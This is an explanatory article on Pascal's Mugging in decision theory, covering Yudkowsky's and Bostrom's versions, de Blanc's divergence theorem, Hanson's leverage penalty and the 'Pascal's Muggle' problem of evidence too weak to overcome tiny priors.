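# Pascal's Mugging, Hanson's Leverage Penalty and "Pascal's Muggle"

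## The mugger's offer and why it troubles expected utility

Pascal's Mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that weighs every outcome by its probability seems to have to give in to a stranger with an absurd promise or threat, if the stranger names a large enough number. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed and named the problem in a blog post in October 2007. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned it into a short dialogue for the journal *Analysis* in 2009.

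### Utility, priors and program length

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A lottery ticket that pays 100 dollars one time in ten and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 10 dollars. An agent that maximises expected utility and values every dollar equally will buy it for any price below 10 dollars.

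The calculation needs probabilities, which depend partly on priors. A hypothesis's prior probability is the probability an agent gives it before seeing the evidence in question. One way to set priors is to favour simple hypotheses, with simplicity measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a description is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

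Solomonoff induction is a formal method of prediction that weights each computable hypothesis by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the prior, so 10 extra bits divide it by about a thousand and 20 by about a million. This reduction is called the complexity penalty. The Solomonoff prior is not computable, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains, so no real machine can run the method exactly, but computable approximations exist. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that used such an approximation and would do the calculation even for an offer that a person would laugh at.

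### Five dollars against 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger asks for five dollars. If he does not get them, he says, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The Matrix is the visible world, which on the stranger's story is itself a computer simulation.)

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the power, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the double arrow, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high, with each three the exponent of the one below it. The universe does not hold enough material to write that number out in ordinary digits. Four arrows repeat the tower-building about 3↑↑↑3 times, with the value of each tower setting the height of the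 next.

Yet a program of a few lines could compute 3↑↑↑↑3 given unlimited time and memory, and Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how much of either a program needs. A hypothesis can therefore include this vast number without becoming much longer.

Yudkowsky concedes that the stranger's story is far more complex than its few English words suggest. A full specification would have to include an outer world able to simulate arbitrarily large machines, and a wizard inside our world who stays in touch with an operator outside it. The story's prior probability is therefore tiny, but not nearly as small as 3↑↑↑↑3 is large. Even if 3↑↑↑↑3 is multiplied by a decimal with as many zeros after the point as the Bible has letters, followed by a 1, the result is still 3↑↑↑↑3 for all practical purposes, and the agent must weigh that against five dollars.

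One obvious repair is to penalize hypotheses for the time and memory they would need as well as for their length. Yudkowsky considered this and called it a hack. It would stop the mugger, but an agent that reasoned this way should also conclude that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computing. Readers of the post questioned the size of the harm instead of its probability. Some pointed out that 3↑↑↑↑3 people would not fit into the reachable universe. Another suggestion was to count identical lives only once, which would cap the harm because there are only so many different ways to be human. Neither idea solves the problem, because the stranger can instead threaten 3↑↑↑↑3 units of whatever the agent considers bad, which works unless there is a limit to how bad things can get.

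### A sum with no limit

Three invented hypotheses show the mechanism. They take 10, 20 and 30 bits to specify. Under each, the agent's next act determines whether some number of people live or die, and each life counts as one unit of utility.

| Length of hypothesis | Prior probability | Lives at stake | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 10^-3 | 10^3 | about 1 |
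| 20 bits | about 10^-6 | 10^30 | about 10^24 |
| 30 bits | about 10^-9 | 10^300 | about 10^291 |

Each step adds ten bits, which divides the prior by about a thousand, while the exponent of the stakes grows tenfold. The 10-bit hypothesis roughly breaks even. The 30-bit hypothesis contributes far more to the sum than the other two, and a 40-bit hypothesis in the same pattern, with 10^3000 lives at stake, would contribute far more again, about 10^2988. If the list continues this way, the sum grows without limit.

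This is a worse problem than losing five dollars, because an agent chooses between acts by comparing their expected utilities, and it can't do that if the sums don't converge, even when there is no mugger. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2013 follow-up essay, *Pascal's Muggle*, where he also explained why the same weights cause no trouble in ordinary prediction. Utilities have no upper limit, but no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so in prediction the contributions shrink with the weights and the total converges.

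Yudkowsky had talked over a variant of the problem in the summer of 2006 with, among others, Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University. In December 2007 de Blanc, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a general result. His agent faces an unknown function that takes a whole number (the agent's act) and returns a whole number (the outcome). The agent has tried finitely many inputs and knows what came back. De Blanc assumes the following:

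- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen.
- These probabilities have a computable floor. Some program can work out, from the code of each such function, a positive number below which its probability does not fall. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The utility of outcomes is unbounded, and its absolute value never drops below some computable function that is itself unbounded.

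Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any input the agent has not yet tried is undefined. A computable utility function therefore gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

The proof runs the first n programs in a standard list on the untried input and defines B(n) as the largest output among those that finish. De Blanc shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a new maximum, he constructs a hypothesis that matches everything observed so far but predicts that the new act will lead to an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as that maximum. An algorithm can construct these hypotheses, so their probabilities have a lower bound that shrinks only at a computable rate. B therefore exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often, and each time it does, utility multiplied by probability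 is at least 1 in absolute value. Because the expected utility series has infinitely many terms of at least this size, it cannot converge.

The argument depends on the first requirement, that the agent rule out no computable world that fits the data, and not on halving the prior for each bit. A much harsher penalty on complexity would also fail, as long as its floor was computable. In *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one user tried to avoid the theorem by choosing a convenient set of possible worlds. Another replied that the agent has no such choice, because every function that agrees with the known values must have a positive probability.

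De Blanc's theorem assumes an agent that cares about what it perceives, whereas the person with the five dollars will never see the mugger's victims. Yudkowsky linked to the paper as "similar-but-different". In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. He called the assumption about perception perhaps his most questionable, and compared it to supposing that a person cares about the perception of family and friends rather than about the family and friends. The proof doesn't cover an agent with other concerns, though its expected utility may still diverge. De Blanc also listed a smaller set of hypotheses and an uncomputable utility function as ways out, and thought the simplest might be a bounded utility function, which has a ceiling that no outcome can exceed.

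### Pascal's Wager and the hope that the possibilities cancel

The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, who argued that a sensible person should live as a believer because the reward is infinite if God exists and the loss is only finite if he does not. Any positive probability of an infinite reward gives an infinite expected utility.

Philosophers have a familiar answer to Pascal's Wager, the many-gods objection that other gods are possible and some of them might reward other conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not, and add that a machine that dispensed infinite pleasure would serve as well as a rival god. Once every way of life carries some chance of an infinite reward, they all have the same infinite expected utility, and the Wager gives no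 reason to choose one over another. Yudkowsky thought this easily defeated the Wager, because infinities are "featureless and blank" and one is as big as another.

Any nonzero chance of an infinite harm has the same infinite expected harm, but the mugger's number is finite, so the probability still matters. A one-in-a-trillion chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths has exactly twice the expected harm of a one-in-two-trillion chance.

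Several readers of the 2007 post nonetheless tried the same kind of answer. They argued that the possibilities should cancel, since the stranger might kill the people because he got the money, or spare them because he did not. Typing a random string of letters might also doom just as many people in some outer universe, and nobody avoids typing for that reason. Yudkowsky replied that the possibilities would have to cancel exactly, and that nothing forces them to. An AI calculating the two probabilities would have no reason to make them match. If they agreed to a billion decimal places and then differed, the difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still be beyond comparison with anything on Earth. Yudkowsky also considered a difference of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, where a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol and a googol is 10^100. Even that would not noticeably shrink the product.

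The stranger's threat is also at least weak evidence that refusing makes the deaths more likely than paying does, because people do what they say they will do more often than chance would predict. A sceptical reader thought payment could just as easily make the deaths more likely. Yudkowsky answered that the agent would then refuse because of the imaginary 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and concern for them would still determine its other decisions. The cancellation reply works only if someone gives a reason for the two probabilities to be exactly equal, and the commenters only had reasons for thinking them close.

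### Bostrom's dialogue

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise and used neither up-arrows nor Solomonoff induction. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back double its contents the next day. Pascal declines, and declines again when offered ten times the contents. When the mugger asks how likely he is to keep his word, Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents.

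Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres. He thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will pay him back 100 livres, but a much lower chance of 20,000, since he doubts that the mugger has that much money. At this stage, his probability falls fast enough as the promise grows that he still has good reason to refuse.

The mugger then removes the reason for it by claiming to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to provide any finite amount of money or utility. Pascal puts the odds that this is true at 1 in a quadrillion. He gives odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the mugger both has the powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night.

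Ten livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the mugger calls one Util. At a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives an expected value of 100 happy days. Subtracting the one day that the wallet is worth leaves Pascal with an expected gain of 99, so he hands over the wallet.

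Before the bargaining turns to magic, Pascal grants that his utility is unbounded and that it adds up across happy days, so that 2,000 days are twice as good as 1,000. He does not believe in risk aversion (preferring a safe option to a gamble with the same expected value) or in discounting the future (counting a later day for less than an earlier one). The mugger remarks that he does not strictly need these last two concessions, because he can promise enough utility, in any finite amount, to make up for whatever Pascal would deduct. Pascal also accepts, with less discussion, that the story is possible and so must have a probability above zero, and that a single probability can cover any promise the mugger might make.

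Near the end, Pascal says he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity, with the Wager in mind. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", so Pascal can't reject the offer on those grounds. In a footnote, Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with naming the problem.

### Refusing to name the odds first

The first published reply, Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009), appeared in the same issue of *Analysis* and addressed Pascal's use of a single probability. It describes a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Nobody would want to go first. In a second game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m multiplied by 1/n is more than 1, which is the same as m being higher than n. Bostrom's Pascal has agreed to go first, because he gives his odds before the mugger names the payoff. If he waits for the promise, he can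 give lower odds for a larger one.

A 2010 LessWrong post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, objects that the odds need not fall in this way. The mugger would produce every reward by the same magic, so the size of the promise does not affect how likely he is to have it. This seems right about the story as Bostrom tells it. A man in an alley is less likely to have 20,000 livres than 100, but a being who can provide any finite quantity can provide the larger sum as easily as the smaller. As long as Pascal gives this unlimited power some fixed probability, however low, some promise will be large enough to outweigh it.

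The online essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* sides with Baumann and tries to show that the single figure is incoherent. It argues that if each of infinitely many possible offers had at least some fixed chance of being honoured, the chances would add up to infinity. But chances must total no more than 1 only when the events are mutually exclusive, and these are not, because a mugger with unlimited powers could honour more than one offer. The essay's more persuasive objection is that "any promise" includes promises whose fulfilment no procedure could check, such as one about a digit of an uncomputable number. Bostrom's mugger could avoid that objection by promising only happy days of life.

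*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), a dialogue published by Cambridge University Press, picks up the scene when the mugger asks for the odds on any promise at all. Here Pascal refuses to name odds before he hears the reward, so the mugger asks instead for a rule that gives the probability that he could deliver x days of bliss, for any x. Pascal offers 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)). That is about one in a billion for a single day, and for large x it falls as fast as the reward rises, so the expected gain from any one promise stays below a millionth of a day.

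To value the deal as a whole, Pascal must also guess which promise is coming. He gives a promise of x days a probability of 1/2^x, which makes the whole deal worth a few billionths of a day, so he seems safe. Then the mugger's Boss arrives, and the mugger tells Pascal she has assured him that for a promise of x days there will be 2^x further people silently promising the same. The new factor cancels the 1/2^x, so the terms of the sum now rise towards a millionth, and infinitely many such terms have no finite total. Pascal finds the story about the Boss incredible and gives it one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing an infinite sum by 1,000 quadrillion still leaves it infinite.

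Pascal can avoid handing over his wallet by adopting a new rule under which the probability falls exponentially with x. The mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal admits that he has no other reason for adopting it. In response to Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson had proposed an independent reason for the probability to fall as the stakes rise.

Hiller and Hasan instead return to cancellation. They have a stranger point out that one of the mugger's associates might reward Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion days precisely because he refused. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility but not to its counterparts. For each fantastic reward that might follow from paying, the stranger says, an equally large one is equally likely to follow from not paying, so Pascal may disregard both. In a footnote, Hiller and Hasan add that the mugger's testimony should count against him. Someone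 with powers over whole dimensions would be unlikely to bother with a wallet, so the mugger's trying to get one is evidence that he lacks such powers.

This argument only partly meets Yudkowsky's demand for exact equality. The stranger admits that some of these possibilities may be objectively likelier than others, and even that Pascal should perhaps take the offer if the totals differ. But he claims that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to favour either side. That fairly describes a person in an alley, who has only rough probabilities and can treat two unknown quantities as equal for want of anything better. It applies less well to a machine that computes its priors, since the machine will have two definite numbers and no guarantee that they match. The footnote does not solve this problem, because if the mugger's words lower the odds, the two sides are unequal again, in the direction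 that Yudkowsky had already said would make no difference.

### How large the number has to be

Yudkowsky was not happy with Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a thousand quadrillion, or 10^18. In *Pascal's Muggle* he wrote that he would readily give a random person less than one chance in 10^18 of being a lord of the Matrix. On that view, the offer is bad by ordinary calculation and there is no puzzle. A complexity penalty of 60 bits is enough to offset 10^18. Even a googol lives would take only 332 bits to offset, and a full description of the mugger's home universe, its laws and his motives could well need more than that.

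For the penalty to cancel a googolplex, however, the hypothesis would have to be about a googol bits long, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Yet "10 to the power of 10 to the power of 100" is a short phrase. A number written out in n binary digits is smaller than 2^n, and the penalty for n bits is 2 to the power of minus n, so the penalty at least cancels any number that has to be spelled out digit by digit. Only numbers with descriptions far shorter than their digits can outgrow the penalty. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that the mugger needs at least two stacked exponentiations.

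The three invented hypotheses show the same thing if we add 1,000 bits to each to describe a realistic amount of machinery. Every contribution then shrinks by a factor of about 10^301. The hypothesis with 10^300 lives at stake, which had contributed 10^291, now contributes about one ten-billionth. But this fixed penalty only delays the rapid growth in contributions by a step, since the next hypothesis in the series, with 10^3000 lives, still contributes around 10^2687.

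This criticism applies more to Bostrom's figure than to his argument. His mugger claims he can deliver any finite amount, so if Pascal had given a probability of one in 10^30, the mugger would presumably have offered 10^32 days. Yudkowsky objects that the small figure hides the source of the problem, which is that the size of a hypothetical world can grow much faster than the length of its description. It also makes the problem seem to be about any large number with a small probability. He thinks hypotheses about the ordinary physical universe, taken at face value, do not involve numbers big enough to raise the problem.

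## Hanson's leverage penalty

Robin Hanson joined the comments under *Pascal's Mugging* two days after the post appeared. By then, readers had proposed giving a low prior to any state of the world in which very many people come to harm. Yudkowsky had already rejected this, pointing out that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The number of people who would have died, he argued, did not make ignition any less likely.

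Hanson suggested that mass harm has a "low correlation" with whatever a randomly chosen person claims the power to bring about. A disaster for 3↑↑↑↑3 people could then be as likely as the laws of physics make it, but it is unlikely that a man in an alley, or the person he stops, decides whether it happens.

Michael Vassar, another commenter, called this "fairly trivially provable" but gave no proof. Yudkowsky had first read Hanson's comment as one more arbitrary penalty on people getting hurt, and Vassar's remark made him look for a reason behind it. He realized that 3↑↑↑↑3 people cannot all have sole control over each other's existence. Among N people, only a few can control the fate of all the rest, so the chance of being one of them falls as 1/N. The argument applies to promises to save lives as much as to threats. Yudkowsky thought it addressed the root of the problem, though he did not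 consider it a full formal answer.

### Counting the people in control

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky named the idea the leverage penalty and made the count more exact. Because most outcomes depend on several people, he counts someone as solely responsible for an outcome if the causal chain runs through no more than 10 people's decisions. He defines a person's fate as something so decisive that at most 10 occasions can settle it. He concludes that an agent picked at random from everyone who exists has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fate of X people.

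The bound follows from counting pairs. Suppose N people exist, and pair each of them with everyone who is ever solely responsible for their fate. That makes at most 10 × 10 = 100 pairs per person, or 100N in total. Anyone responsible for X people accounts for X pairs, so at most 100N/X people can have that responsibility, or 100/X of the population. This fraction doesn't depend on N, so the bound holds for any finite population.

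Yudkowsky also gives a version of the penalty that doesn't refer to people. It uses a causal graph, a map of what affects what, and limits the share of nodes that can be in a unique position to affect 3↑↑↑3 other nodes. He sets infinite graphs aside because a problem that arises only with infinity may be caused by infinity itself.

Hanson replied under the essay that Yudkowsky had "not at all misunderstood" his suggestion, and that he had not given it much thought at the time. He agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem but expected people to come up with new scenarios that would upset it.

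One reader had already described a scenario in which a lord of the Matrix runs simulations of human civilization one after another. In each, he offers a few people the chance to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. If one person in a billion gets the offer, leverage over a googolplex people is far more common than one in a googolplex. A speck of dust does not decide anyone's fate, so the 100/X bound does not apply directly, but a similar count limits the total harm. Every simulation would receive specks from a googolplex earlier refusals, and there is a limit to how much its inhabitants can suffer. If the harms simply add up, the average refusal can do no more damage than a billion ruined lives. Multiplying that by the one-in-a-billion chance of getting the offer gives an expected harm of at most one ruined life.

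### Combining leverage with complexity

Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis in bits, and N the number of lives that the agent controls if the hypothesis is true. With the complexity penalty alone, the prior is proportional to 2^-K and the hypothesis contributes N × 2^-K to expected utility. The leverage penalty divides the prior by N, so the contribution becomes

N × (2^-K / N) = 2^-K.

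The number of lives cancels. For the three invented hypotheses in the previous section, this gives:

| Length of hypothesis | Lives at stake | Prior with both penalties | Contribution before | Contribution now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10^3 | about 10^-6 | about 1 | about 10^-3 |
| 20 bits | 10^30 | about 10^-36 | about 10^24 | about 10^-6 |
| 30 bits | 10^300 | about 10^-309 | about 10^291 | about 10^-9 |

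The 40-bit hypothesis with 10^3000 lives now adds about 10^-12 of a life, and the whole infinite series adds up to about a thousandth of a life. The sum over all hypotheses also converges if no program is the beginning of another, because Kraft's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then keeps the total of the 2^-K terms at or below 1.

De Blanc's theorem does not rule this out, because the leverage penalty violates the theorem's assumption that the probabilities have a computable lower bound. Under the penalty, a short program that puts an enormous number of lives at stake gets a correspondingly tiny prior.

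The leverage penalty is not enough by itself. Yudkowsky shows this with a buyer who assigns a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3 to the mugger's offer to save 3↑↑↑3 people for five dollars, so the expected result is one life saved. The buyer thinks some charities do better, so he asks whether the mugger would save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny. The mugger agrees. The probability is now 500/3↑↑↑3, the expected result is still one life, and the buyer pays the penny.

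With a complexity penalty, the offer is no longer a bargain. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to specify, the penny buys about 10^-301 of a life in expectation. Without the complexity penalty, the sum of expected lives saved would also diverge, because an offer to save 3↑↑↑3 lives would contribute one life, an offer to save 3↑↑↑3 + 1 would contribute another, and so on without end. The sum of the probabilities would diverge too, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite total.

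A prior over population sizes must fall faster than 1/N overall to add up to 1, but it can still be far above 1/N at a few widely spaced numbers. A short program computes 3↑↑↑3, so the complexity penalty leaves it with vastly more probability than 1/3↑↑↑3, even though most numbers of roughly that size get less than their 1/N. A mugger would choose one of these exceptions, so the requirement that the prior add up to 1 doesn't replace the leverage penalty.

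### Pigs, giant minds and very long lives

Vassar himself objected in 2007 that the man with the button could threaten to create a factory farm of 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs, which is worse than killing 3↑↑↑↑3 humans if disutilities add up. The factor of 1/N came from the idea that you might have been any of the N people. Someone who cares about pigs but does not think they could have been one faces stakes that grow without a matching penalty. Another commenter said the solution fails unless ethics and reasoning about observers use the same measure.

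Others found threats with only one victim. One reader proposed that the mugger might threaten a giant mind whose death would matter as much as 3↑↑↑↑3 human deaths, and suggested in reply that in such a world you should expect to be a figment inside that mind. In 2013 a reader imagined a kidnapper with an immortality drug who threatens to leave you tied up in a spaceship for 3↑↑↑3 years.

The version with causal nodes handles most of these cases, because pigs and the parts of a giant mind are also made of nodes. It also covers the spaceship case. Yudkowsky sometimes counts centuries of life instead of persons, and almost all the centuries in the victim's life come after the kidnapping. A randomly chosen century has only about one chance in 3↑↑↑3 of being the one in which the victim could still have paid.

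Hanson's penalty is harder to apply to a second of pain with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3 units. It applies if pain that intense requires an equally vast brain, because that brain has nodes to count, but not if the intensity is just a number in the agent's utility function. The agent could penalize large utilities directly, but Hanson's argument that few people can control many others would not justify that penalty.

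### Victims who know they are powerless

Yudkowsky also anticipated that the mugger could argue that you are not one of his victims, because he will tell them they are powerless and nobody has told you this. Yudkowsky replied that, in general, wherever anyone has and uses this kind of power, the vast majority of minds are subject to it.

A commenter objected that Solomonoff induction has no way to consider scenarios in general. It evaluates each program separately, and one of those programs describes exactly the world in the mugger's story. The description needs far fewer than 10^50 bits, so its prior is above 2^(-10^50), and multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that prior barely reduces it. If the story is true, you are certainly the person in control, so there is no reason to divide by N. The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky would have to abandon Solomonoff induction or modify it.

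In 2013 a reader noticed that the leverage penalty looks like the complexity penalty for specifying which observer you are. Picking an arbitrary item from a list of N takes log2(N) bits, which gives a penalty factor of 2^-log2(N), or 1/N. But special items can take far fewer bits, so the complexity penalty does not always include the leverage penalty. "The first person on the list" is a short description however long the list is, and so is "the only one who was not told". To get the full factor of 1/N, an agent has to treat every position in a world as equally likely, including positions that are easy to describe, which Solomonoff induction does not do.

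### People who overhear the offer

The same reader asked whether other people in the street, who have no leverage, are free to believe that five dollars from you would save 3↑↑↑3 lives. They have seen and heard the same things as you, so it would be odd for them to reach a probability 3↑↑↑3 times higher. The reader imagined a few bystanders stepping forward to interfere, until others pointed out that this would cut their chance of success by a factor of 3↑↑↑3.

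A reply in the thread proposed applying the penalty to a person's location. If 3↑↑↑3 people exist, being within earshot of the one who controls their fate is almost as improbable as being that person. With a hundred onlookers, the probability rises only from 1 in 3↑↑↑3 to about 100 in 3↑↑↑3. Another reply noted that the argument need not mention the person being mugged, because the mugger is also one person among 3↑↑↑3. On either account, you and the onlookers can agree that the mugger's claim is extremely improbable.

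A further comment used a lottery on a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people to explain the agreement. Catherine wins, and someone who seems to be a lottery official asks for her identity card. That day, one person in 3↑↑3 is posing as an official to steal people's cards. Since there is one real official and an unimaginable number of pranksters, Catherine should keep her card unless the prize is worth enormously more, and anyone watching should think the same. The low probability here comes from the ratio of pranksters to real officials, so the mugger might avoid it by describing a small population and a gigantic reward, which is the same gap as in the case of the second of intense pain.

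### The link to the doomsday argument

According to another comment in the 2007 thread, the change to Solomonoff induction would have to make it accept Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably end soon. Mogensen (2019) gives an example in *Doomsday rings twice*. Suppose that either 100 billion or 100 trillion humans will ever live, and you are number 60 billion. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all observers of your kind, which makes your birth rank 1,000 times more probable if the total is 100 billion. Someone who began 95% confident in the larger total should end up about 98% confident in the smaller one.

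Mogensen's own argument, which is closer to Hanson's idea, replaces birth rank with importance. Suppose we live in a dangerous period that will settle humanity's long-run future, and that the 10 billion people alive during it are the most important ever. They make up a tenth of humanity if the total is 100 billion, but only one person in 10,000 if it is 100 trillion. By the same calculation, someone who starts out 95% confident in a long future ends up about 98% confident in a short one. Mogensen points out that we can avoid this conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future. The leverage penalty leaves the same option open. It applies to the combination of a vast population and your control over it, so an agent can keep believing in the population and stop believing in the control.

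Many philosophers answer the doomsday argument with the self-indication assumption, under which a world is more probable in proportion to the number of observers in it. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that any other view must accept the doomsday argument. In Mogensen's example, the assumption multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000, which exactly cancels the shift from birth rank. But it seems to cancel the leverage penalty too, because the probability of a world with N people gains a factor of N, which offsets your 1/N chance of being the one in control. The contribution to expected utility then returns to N × 2^-K.

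The self-indication assumption also has a serious problem. In a case that Mogensen takes from Bostrom, physicists plan a cheap experiment to decide between two theories, one with a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the assumption already favours the more populous theory by a trillion to one. In the mugger's case, the same reasoning would favour the existence of 3↑↑↑3 people so strongly that no evidence could overturn the conclusion.

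Mogensen also argues that the importance version does not share the flaw in the original. Birth rank is no evidence once you know where and when you live, because exactly one observer occupies that spot whichever total is right. Importance is different, as we can see by taking the steps in order:

1. The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000.
2. Learning exactly where and when you live divides them by 1,000, since the larger total offers 1,000 times as many places to be.
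3. Learning that your period is the decisive one divides them by 1,000 again, if any other stretch of history could equally well have been decisive.

The same steps would leave a factor of 1/N in the mugger's case. The argument is weakest at the condition in the third step, because the mugger can tell a story in which you had to be the one in control.

### Sharing out a world's weight

Wei Dai, another participant in the 2007 discussion, proposed changing the agent's values instead of its beliefs. Each person would count for less the more information it took to specify their universe and find them in it. The weights of all the people in a universe could then never add up to more than the universe's prior, so the sum would converge. Yudkowsky asked whether building a huge arrow that pointed at him from orbit would make his life more valuable, since a simple program could then find him. Bostrom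 asked whether the proposal needed the self-indication assumption. Dai said it did, but that the ceiling on each universe's total weight limited the effect.

Yudkowsky's 2013 picture has a similar limit. The two penalties seemed unrelated and might have been inconsistent, so he looked for a possible reality in which both would match true frequencies. His candidate was a version of Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure physically exists. Each world gets an amount of "magical reality fluid" equal to 2^-K, which is divided among its causal nodes. In a world with 3↑↑↑3 nodes, each gets 1/3↑↑↑3 of that world's total, so a larger population does not give a world more weight.

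Yudkowsky chose the silly name deliberately, because he was confused about this area of philosophy and did not want to mistake his reasoning for a solution. He found the picture somewhat plausible because quantum mechanics seems to work similarly, dividing a fixed total of probability among different outcomes. The picture requires either that only finite worlds exist or that there is some way to divide a finite amount of fluid among infinitely many nodes.

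One reader called the proposal a patch over two theories that do not work together. Yudkowsky replied that he would worry more if he could not visualize a universe in which both held, since theories that are true of the same model cannot contradict each other. This reply defends only the theories' consistency, and he did not claim that Tegmark's multiverse exists. Another reader objected that probabilities should describe the world, so an agent should not change them because its utility calculations go wrong. This is a fair criticism of the multiverse picture, which Yudkowsky admits he adopted partly to make the sum converge. The counting argument gives a separate reason for the factor of 1/N, but only if the agent considers itself equally likely to be anyone in its world.

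Yudkowsky had no better candidate for a prior and thought Hanson's reasoning was by far the best he had heard. But he called the proposal "recent and weak even by my standards" and worried that it might have crazy implications for other problems about observers. He first described the problem as "semi-open", then edited the essay to call it "wide-open".

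## Pascal's Muggle: what happens when the mugger offers proof

An agent should change its mind when the evidence is good enough, but the leverage penalty can make this impossible. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle*, published in May 2013, is named after this problem. In the Harry Potter novels, a Muggle is a person without magic. Pascal's Muggle is an agent that assigns such a low prior probability to having a large impact that no possible evidence could persuade it that it will have one.

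### The hole in the sky

In Yudkowsky's story, the man in the alley offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The agent puts its chance of affecting so many people at about one in a googolplex, and refuses. A wind rises, the man's shabby clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies in them, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. People in the next street scream, so they evidently see it too. The man offers to rearrange the planets and wait for the observatories to confirm it, or to let the agent experiment with the program that runs the googolplex people's universes. The agent admits that the man may well be a lord of the Matrix, but it remains certain that he will not save a googolplex people for five dollars, and the man shrugs and vanishes.

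Bayes' theorem explains the refusal. An agent updates by multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Ordinary evidence can overcome very long odds. Anyone who tosses a coin 20 times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence whose prior probability was about one in a million. Each doubling of the likelihood ratio is one bit of evidence, so 20 tosses supply the 20 bits needed. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take about 3.3 × 10^100 bits.

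Nobody can take in that much information. According to the agent in the story, its eyes send about a hundred megabits a second to the brain, which reduces this to roughly one megabit a second at an early stage of processing. Errors also limit what the evidence can prove. The chance that all of the agent's neurons rearrange themselves by accident and produce the same experience is minute, but it is greater than one in a googolplex. The experience therefore can't be a googolplex times more probable if the mugger is honest than if the mugger is lying.

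Yudkowsky puts the largest likelihood ratio a person could receive in a century at 10^(10^26) to one, "at the absurdly most". He assumes the person receives one megabit a second, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. These inputs give a much lower limit, roughly 10^(4 × 10^16) to one. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so about 3.2 × 10^15 bits arrive, and at that error rate each bit can favour a hypothesis by at most about 10^12 to one. Multiplying the ratios adds their exponents, which gives a total exponent of 12 × 3.2 × 10^15, or about 4 × 10^16.

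Yudkowsky's figure is thus a very loose upper bound, but his argument still holds. A googolplex is 10^(10^100), so at this rate the agent would have to live for more than 10^83 centuries to see enough evidence, and 3↑↑↑3 is vastly larger than a googolplex.

### A theory too important to believe

Yudkowsky's second case has no stranger for the agent to distrust, as it could in the alley. A few days later, the agent is at work in a physics institute when a colleague rushes in with simple equations for dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The equations exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. The agent calculates that, if they are right, our descendants could use dark energy for computing and create about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so everyone now on Earth is in a position to affect a googolplex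 lives. The agent therefore concludes that the equations must be wrong.

The colleague wonders whether the effects of her actions on that future might balance out to the googolth decimal place. The agent finds this implausible. Perhaps a hundred billion people will have lived by the time the future is settled, so her share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion only lowers its exponent from 10^100 to 10^100 − 13.

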